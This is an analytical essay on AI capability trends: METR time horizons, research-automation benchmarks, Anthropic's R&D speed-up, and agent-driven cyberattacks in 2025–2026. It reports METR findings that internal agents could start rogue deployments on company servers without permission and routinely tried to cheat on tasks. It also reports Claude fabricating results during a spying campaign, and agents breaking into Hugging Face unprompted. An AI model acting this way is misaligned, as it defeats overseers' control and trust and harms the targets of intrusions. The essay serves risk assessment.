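Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured by how long tasks take people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The horizon of the best models is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

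The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the human times were systematically off, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which equals about four months of growth at the current pace.

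Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) moved to a bigger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

In March, METR (2026) recalculated models' time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. This made little difference for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40% because the model had done so well on RE-Bench, a public set of AI research engineering tasks. METR thought the scores looked legitimate. So a model can be considerably further ahead in research engineering than on the rest of METR's tasks, as one would expect if companies are training for research first.

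METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap amounts to about a year, and the 40- to 100-fold gap for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking would put that work 19 to 24 months behind software. An agent that has to run accounts through a platform's ordinary website could therefore lag far behind one that writes code, even if both were improving at the same rate.

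Two abilities of the same model can also improve at different rates. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Without doing so, models like GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizon now grows about tenfold in a year. If two horizons started equal and grew at these rates, they would differ by a factor of about 25 after two years. This is only an analogy for research and misuse, because people running agents for either purpose would let them reason in writing.

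METR's headline trend can't show whether AI's hacking ability is ahead of its research ability, because the task suite mixes cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning. Cyber ranges test hacking more directly.

Real work is also harder than benchmark tasks. Naam's comparison implies that on September 1, the horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and about 9 minutes for Google's, when an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours. This makes full automation of research look further away. But criminals' agents also have to deal with messy real websites and suspicious people, so they would probably do worse than on benchmarks too. If the drop in performance is similar for research and misuse, both will arrive later but in the same order.

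### What companies can train for

How quickly an ability improves depends a lot on whether a computer can check the answer. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that led to success. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and maths, where checking is easy and developers have deliberately tried to improve. It cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify. An earlier blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, reported that Epoch AI's general index had also begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This is some evidence for a common cause, though the index includes many coding and maths benchmarks.

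Only some parts of AI research are easy to check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In METR's November tests, the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had noticed a similar weakness in June, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. In the same evaluation, however, it solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved before.

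METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on tasks with easily checked results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Performance also varies within technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

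Misuse divides the same way. Breaking into a server resembles the coding half of AI research, because a computer can check whether an agent got in and copied a file. A company can therefore train for it, and may well want to, since its customers need to find weaknesses in their own systems. Influence campaigns resemble the half that depends on judgment, because a computer can't easily check whether a hundred accounts changed anyone's mind about an election.

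This suggests that research shares a bottleneck with only some kinds of misuse. Fully automating research and running a successful influence campaign may both require better judgment about slow, ambiguous results than AI systems now have. Most hacking and much fraud don't require that improvement, so AI systems could become capable of both well before research is fully automated.

Even the narrower version is true only if judgment carries over from one subject to another. An AI that is good at choosing the next experiment may not be good at predicting what will make voters angry. If judgment doesn't carry over, a company would have to train each skill separately, and it has a much stronger reason to train the one for choosing experiments. However, many customers would pay for an agent that could run a long marketing campaign, and that agent would have most of the capabilities a propagandist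 needs.

### Rogue replication since 2024

METR (2024) studied rogue replication, its name for the kind of scenario that Ngo and Greenblatt debated. It initially thought rogue agents might struggle to earn enough to buy more hardware. By November 2024, it had come to think that even fairly weak agents could earn money in many areas, and it saw no decisive barrier to their growing until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people.

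Rogue AI agents could earn significant revenue from existing scam markets, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of METR's analysis. They could also get chips through illegitimate channels, and authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down groups of agents that hid well. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication and focused on general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

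If METR was right about the revenue, criminals wouldn't have to wait for agents that can do AI research. They could use the same weak agents and handle the bank accounts themselves. But a large scam market doesn't guarantee that agents would earn much from it, because they would have to compete with existing scammers and banks would respond to a surge in fraud. Four months later, METR reported that the agents of the time couldn't reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

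By early 2026 agents were capable enough for METR to assess whether they could start rogue deployments inside AI companies, meaning that they run on a company's computers without its permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. The likely motive was mundane, since training rewards models for solving a problem by whatever means they can find, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains. METR saw agents "routinely" try to cheat on its hardest tasks.

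A criminal's agents wouldn't have to hide from the owner of the servers, but they would still face platforms, banks and police. METR found that agents could start an operation but couldn't keep it going against opposition, which fits the difference between attacks on many targets and one long campaign. The Hugging Face break-in in July is further evidence that agents can get into other people's systems, but much weaker evidence that they can stay there. At the current pace, time horizons have become five or six times as long since METR tested those internal models about nine months ago.

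## How far AI research has been automated

AI companies have automated coding much further than they have automated deciding what to research. The programmer Simon Willison says that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its coding agent, Claude Code, and that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI but doesn't yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor.

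The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how close research is to running without people, but faster coding does change what researchers try. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now test far more ideas.

### Choosing and running experiments

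*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI chooses experiments, separately from how well it codes them. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks are kept secret so that no model can train on them. A sample task, which is not part of the test, is to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The best selection is the one that makes a small model trained on it predict good-quality text most accurately.

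The model under test designs an experiment and describes it in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. It can see its solutions' scores on one set of data, but a hidden set determines the final result.

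For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

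The main measure is the compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

where $C$ is the computing time each needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost \$282 on average, compared with \$9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since (confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). Results differ so much between tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier.

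The quality of models' final solutions has improved much less. Measured against the experts' best scores, it has doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. So AI now reaches an expert's result much sooner, but it isn't surpassing experts' results nearly as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the final solutions. They found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature, but none of the human experts' solutions had one either. The tasks probably leave little room for invention, so they can't show whether AI is worse at it than people. The experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored gains smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

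Agents can run small experiments alone. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did both the research and the coding, about the same as the 0.84 it had when directing a separate coding agent. Doing both itself also cost half as much.

Real research rarely has such a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts never tried the tasks with the scoring hidden, so they might have done worse too. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign yet that progress is slower when the scoring is hidden.

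### Deciding what to research

TasteVal gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Models did worse than people, but only the people could discuss and revise their judgments.

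TASTE measures agreement with experts but, as Jaffe and Sherburn note, not how the projects turn out. If experienced researchers disagree on almost a quarter of the pairs, a company can't easily train a model to choose well by rewarding it for the right answer. The evidence of automation is therefore weakest for setting research direction, which is also the part of research that outsiders can measure least.

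### The speed-up at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

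METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

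AI isn't necessarily the cause of a speed-up like this. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already accelerated in 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic credited human researchers with its Mythos model's jump in ability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

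Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, partly because of its sample size and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Still, researchers could be 12 times faster while the company's progress only doubles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute grows at rate $g_T$ and efficiency at rate $g_A$, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires efficiency to grow

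$$\frac{2(g_A + g_T) - g_T}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_T}{g_A}$$

times as fast as before. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold. This is close to the staff's own answer, though both numbers are rough.

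### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses it if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. Because the threshold is based on speed, a company could cross it while still depending completely on its human researchers.

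In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

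Anthropic's later estimates are in the same range. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

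In their safety frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat automated research as an important capability to track, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind is further ahead than Anthropic, much less of the evidence is public.

### What insiders and forecasters expect

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,324 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*, the signatories thought recent advances suggested that companies may be close to automating AI research. They saw a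 real risk that capabilities would then improve too fast for people to understand or control the systems.

The signatories know about models the public hasn't seen, so their opinion deserves more weight than most. But "may be close" is cautious, and the letter is better evidence that insiders take the possibility seriously than that it will happen by any particular date.

Forecasts differ on when AI research will be automated. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

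Kokotajlo and his colleagues built a model that forecasts AI progress. With the settings Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, its median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was mid-2030. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of those settings with the trend from TasteVal, which moved the date to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI is getting better at choosing problems as fast as it is at choosing experiments.

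Other people expect a slower or less dramatic change. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, suggested that if trends held, agents might match human researchers on hard, months-long projects in under a decade. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

Recent surprises have mostly been about progress being faster than expected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

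### How fast progress would go after automation

The late-misuse argument depends on AI progress being fast once AI has automated research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the feedback loop of AI improving AI can speed itself up.

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI methods, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capability of AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

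$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers how past discoveries affect new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The rest is AI's contribution. Suppose the first term is 0.6, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.6%. The total is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9, so progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or compute. If AI becomes twice as useful to research, the total is 0.6 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.2, and progress accelerates even if the company adds no people or compute.

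Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it has been rising. This is consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled, because Anthropic is also adding staff and computing power.

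The estimate leaves out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn include them and find that a fully automated company would pass the threshold under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the company would pass under fewer of these assumptions, and under none if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending. So a company could automate much of its research without setting off an explosion.

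The main objection to very fast progress is that experiments take computing power, which AI can't produce by thinking faster. If a project takes ten days of researchers' work and ten days of waiting for experiments, making the researchers 12 times faster cuts the total to just under 11 days, a speedup of 1.85 times. Even infinitely fast researchers would only halve the time. Better choices of experiments would help more. If they made each experiment 2.3 times as productive, the ten days of waiting would shrink to a little over four, and with very fast researchers the project could be more than four times as fast.

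Cotra's calculation is more optimistic because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. On that assumption, a hundredfold increase in labour would make the search for better methods ten times as fast, compared with only about twice as fast for the project in the example of the waiting researchers. The dispute over the fourth premise is largely about which estimate is closer to the truth, and the companies hold most of the evidence that would settle it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

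In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If he is right, progress could be fast without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies need it to discover better algorithms.

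Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Anthropic has now published its own record. Outsiders can use these records to measure progress without relying on benchmarks where models already score near the maximum, but the records don't cover the later stage of reinforcement learning.

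Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from broad ones that matter in the wider economy. If automated research mainly improved the narrow ones, AI could get much better at improving AI without getting much better at running an influence campaign. Governments would then have more time than the late-misuse argument suggests.

The evidence supports a weak form of the fourth premise. AI already seems to be speeding up its own development, and full automation would very probably speed it up further. No one yet knows whether ten years of progress would fit into one or two.

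### The stage reached by December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, AI probably does most research tasks at Anthropic, while people choose the direction and catch mistakes. It is very unlikely that any company has fully automated its research by Cotra's definition, under which losing all its technical staff would slow progress by less than a quarter. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

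Parity is harder to rule out. It would mean that losing the human researchers would slow progress less than losing AI would. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would leave progress at 1.2 times the old rate, a fall of 40%. On Cotra's figures, the fall would be a little over half, because the easy ideas are gone and people would have to find the harder ones without AI. Parity probably hasn't been reached yet, but the two losses may no longer be very far apart.

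Full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 is plausible if AI's judgment about research directions improves as quickly as its choice of experiments has. If that judgment improves slowly, or computing power limits progress, the 2030s are more likely. Since full automation has not happened yet, any large-scale autonomous misuse that has already occurred came before it.

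## Cyberattacks as a test of the argument

Hacking has the best evidence of all the kinds of misuse the argument covers. A government institute has tested AI agents on whole attacks, OpenAI has rated its own models against a published threshold, and investigators have described real attacks carried out mostly by agents.

By autumn 2026, agents were breaking into large numbers of organisations with very little human help, and no company had fully automated its AI research. The argument that dangerous misuse comes only after that automation is therefore wrong for attacks of this kind. But nobody has publicly shown an agent that can keep an operation going for months inside a network whose defenders are looking for it, so that capability could still arrive only after AI research is automated.

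### What a cyber range measures

The simplest tests of hacking are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across several machines. A model can therefore excel at the challenges and still fail partway through an attack on a network.

Cyber ranges test the whole attack sequence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most useful series of these tests. For its early ranges, AISI had experts build a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses, and started the agent at the point where an attacker first gets access. AISI measured how far the agent got towards controlling the network and how often it gained full control.

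A range leaves out the beginning and end of an operation. The agent doesn't have to choose a victim, sell what it steals, negotiate a ransom or stay hidden for three months. In the early ranges, it also faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, somebody might notice the alarms and remove the agent, which would then have to find another way in. This omission matters a lot because the late-misuse argument is about agents that can recover when something goes wrong.

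### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

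Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment. A later version completed both ranges, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was. One of their points, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

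AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas and automated protection on its machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI gave the agents a single objective, to take control of the research area. It gave them no login details for the network and didn't plant a way in.

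OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer models solved the range in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about \$50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost \$429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

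Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would still have about a 5% chance of achieving them. The runs are also weak evidence about other networks, because all twelve attacked the same one. Still, \$168 is surely far less than a skilled team would charge for the job, which in Goldstein and Sastry's terms is evidence of performance, not just plausibility.

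The agents also formed hypotheses about how the protected systems behaved, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen agents work this way in its earlier ranges.

### The conditions of the test

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits that AISI put on its result:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would not perform like this.
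- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to incidents.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.
- An error in the setup let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

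The setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error alone doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem, because the median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a good security team plenty of time to notice and respond.

In other ways the test may understate the danger. According to Zorz, AISI thought that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results. A criminal could have all three. Zorz also reports that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

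Results from another evaluator, Irregular, suggest that the newest models are still unreliable on harder or more varied tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on a benchmark of end-to-end attacks was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard, and neither model solved any rated Elite.

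Progress has still been fast. In April the best model completed a weakly defended range in three of ten attempts, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a hardened one every time. Forecasts had also underestimated the pace. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend.

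### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capabilities. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the more serious "Critical" rating for its upcoming model Astra. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating.

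A model is Critical for cyber if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at every level of severity and without human intervention.
2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

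Because either condition is enough, a model that excels at finding flaws could be Critical even if it were very bad at running an attack. Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September was about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also compromised a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

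Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, since the agents were given a goal and had to work out the whole attack. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But neither condition requires a model to stay in a network for weeks, deal with defenders who fight back, or cause any particular amount of damage. A model that can break into a hardened company in an afternoon can be rated Critical even if it can't carry out some kinds of large-scale autonomous misuse.

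OpenAI also rates models on AI self-improvement, which allows a rough comparison between cyber capability and research automation. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cyber and High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, is also Critical for cyber but below High for self-improvement. OpenAI chose the thresholds separately, and Critical may not be equally hard to reach on both scales. Still, if one missing ability held back both cyberattacks and AI research, it would be a little surprising for a model to be so far along in one and not the other.

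### Attacks from November 2025 to September 2026

The tests show what agents can do when researchers supply the network and switch off the safeguards. Real attacks are better evidence of what criminals and spies gain from using agents. The Hugging Face break-in isn't an example of such use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had instructed the agents to attack the company.

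In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, treats the campaign as a shift from AI that helps hackers to AI that does the hacking. By share of labour, the campaign was autonomous misuse, but it is a hard case because the few decisions people made may have mattered most. Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so people had to check its results.

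Soon afterwards, a hacker used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and took about 150 gigabytes of data, according to the security company Gambit Security. Some of the agencies denied being breached. The hacker kept directing the chatbot during the attack, so this was closer to assisted than autonomous misuse. If Gambit Security is right about the theft, the case shows that harm doesn't necessarily increase with autonomy.

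By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country, according to Booz Allen Hamilton. In September, Google's threat researchers described a criminal group whose AI agents had compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, who expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

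The most important case for the late-misuse argument began on September 25, when a hacker launched a group of agents that tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over the next few weeks. They breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker had no further work to do after launching the agents. The agents ran on DeepSeek models and Claude Code, and the AI cost about \$5,000.

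### The attacks of October and November 2026

In October, attackers' agent spent 48 hours trying to get into the coding platform OpenCode, according to the platform's founder. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent those users' money, up to \$1,700 in some cases.

Later that month, the security company TrendAI described three operations against organisations in Japan, which it had studied through servers the attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings:

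| AI's share of the work | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| 44 agents handled the attack from first search to final report | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan | The agents checked for weaknesses and wrote a report on each organisation |
| A person led, and a language model helped with planning and tools | Several organisations over 24 days | In one intrusion, theft of land and business records, login details and email data |
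| AI only helped to write tools | At least six campaigns from January to October | Attacks on exposed network equipment and servers in several countries |

The confirmed theft came from a human-led operation, and the campaigns that lasted longest used the least AI. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the 44 agents had been active for only a short time. But the cases fit the idea that agents are good at starting attacks and people are still better at sustaining them.

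Google published another report in November and announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, the report covered three systems:

- exploit_agent attacked computers whose owners hadn't yet installed security updates, without a hacker directing each step. Google found data stolen from victims on its server but didn't disclose how many there were.
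- Attackers used CAIRN in intrusions against organisations that included some in the US aerospace sector.
- Someone used a tool based on a system called PentAGI to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia.

Google added that the attacks often left recognisable traces and that some of the AI-written exploits didn't work. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that the autonomous agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools and also left distinctive traces.

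On November 24, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers only what a typical hacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to compromise the European Commission.

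These reports are biased in two opposite directions. Security companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to make the attacks sound impressive. But investigators learned about several of the operations because somebody had left a server exposed. Careful attackers don't do that, so the known cases probably come disproportionately from careless ones, and better operations may be going undetected.

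### Agents that fail eleven times out of twelve

The late-misuse argument assumes that large-scale misuse needs agents that rarely make serious mistakes. But the agents in the September campaign succeeded against about one target in twelve, and that was enough for large-scale misuse.

If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings the attacker $v$ when it succeeds, attacking pays on average if

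$$v > \frac{c}{p}$$

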